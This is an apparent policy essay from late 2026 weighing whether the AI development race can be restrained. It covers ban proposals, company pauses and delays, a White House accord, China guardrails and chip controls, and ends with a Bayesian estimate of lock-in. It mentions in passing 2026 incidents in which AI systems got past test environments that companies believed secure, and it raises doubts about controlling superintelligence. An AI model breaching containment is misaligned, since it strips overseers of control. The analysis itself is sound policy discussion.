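Supporters of prohibition can argue that restraint has become possible, since they can now quote people who run AI companies, whereas a year earlier they mostly had to make their case against the companies. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence in response to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a proponent of mutual sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Wang found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are, and he urged researchers to leave the "default path". OpenAI's essay likewise supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

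That could help in a trust dilemma, because a developer that believes its rivals are also frightened has less reason to expect them to exploit its caution. But campaigners for a ban should not count these executives as allies, because the OpenAI essay calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI and Amodei explicitly rejects a halt. A rule that each company interprets for itself is also very different from a ban that inspectors could enforce.

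A second reading is that little has changed. OpenAI resumed training within two weeks, the accord is voluntary, the guardrails with China have no content, and the president still opposes anything that would stifle the industry. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking about military uses, expects fatal AI mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider. If he is right, the incidents of 2026 were too mild to change the race. But this reading is premature. Congress took about seven months to respond to Enron, even with a second scandal adding pressure, and fewer than five months had passed between OpenAI's disclosure and early December.

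Amodei takes a third view, that the world should slow down but not stop. KTVU reported that he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, thinks the benefits are great, and believes that developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

Amodei's claim that a halt is infeasible is a prediction about what other developers and governments would do, and it is more likely to come true when the head of a leading company makes it. Whether a halt is also undesirable, as he says, depends mostly on whether developers can learn to control their systems at the pace they have chosen. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against this, since the companies had believed their test environments were secure, but they are not decisive because the failures did limited damage and led to repairs. Amodei's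 promise to stop would be more reassuring if outsiders could decide when its condition had been met, since a company that has just raised $81 billion from investors has a strong incentive to keep believing that its work is safe.

### Applying the criteria

| Development | Binding? | Checked by outsiders? | Has it outlasted the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Partly, but reviewers had not verified the repairs | No, it ended within eleven days |
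| White House accord | No | Auditors are due by the end of 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Guardrails with China | No terms yet | No | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic's delay | No | Rests mainly on the company's word | Yes, but it is due to end in January |
| Chip controls | Yes, but horizontal | Yes, by government investigators | Probably, if Congress writes them into law |

By these tests, the race had mostly returned to its earlier course by early December. No government had set a binding limit on frontier development. Some outside checking has begun, but it concerns safeguards more than the pace of development. The one slowdown that outlasted the alarm is short and voluntary. The chip controls are a more definite change, though they may strengthen the rivalry that makes vertical restraint difficult.

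It does not follow that the race is locked in. A return to the old course is what lock-in would produce, but a year like this was also fairly likely if restraint is possible and institutions are simply slow. Suppose that somebody began 2026 thinking there was a 60 per cent chance of lock-in. They might expect a year of brief pauses and no binding limits with 90 per cent probability if the race is locked in, and with 60 per cent probability if it is not. Bayes' rule then gives

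(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.69,

so the year should raise their estimate only from 60 to 69 per cent. A second such year would be more telling. If they thought it had just a 20 per cent chance of happening in a world where restraint was possible, their estimate would rise to 91 per cent by the end of 2027. The numbers are invented, but a failure to act means more once legislators and diplomats have had time to act.

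Some of that evidence will come in January 2027, when the new Congress meets, the accord's minimum standards fall due and Anthropic plans to begin training its next model. If Anthropic postponed the start again because its safeguards were not ready, without a new incident forcing it to, that would be a stronger sign of restraint than anything a developer did in 2026.
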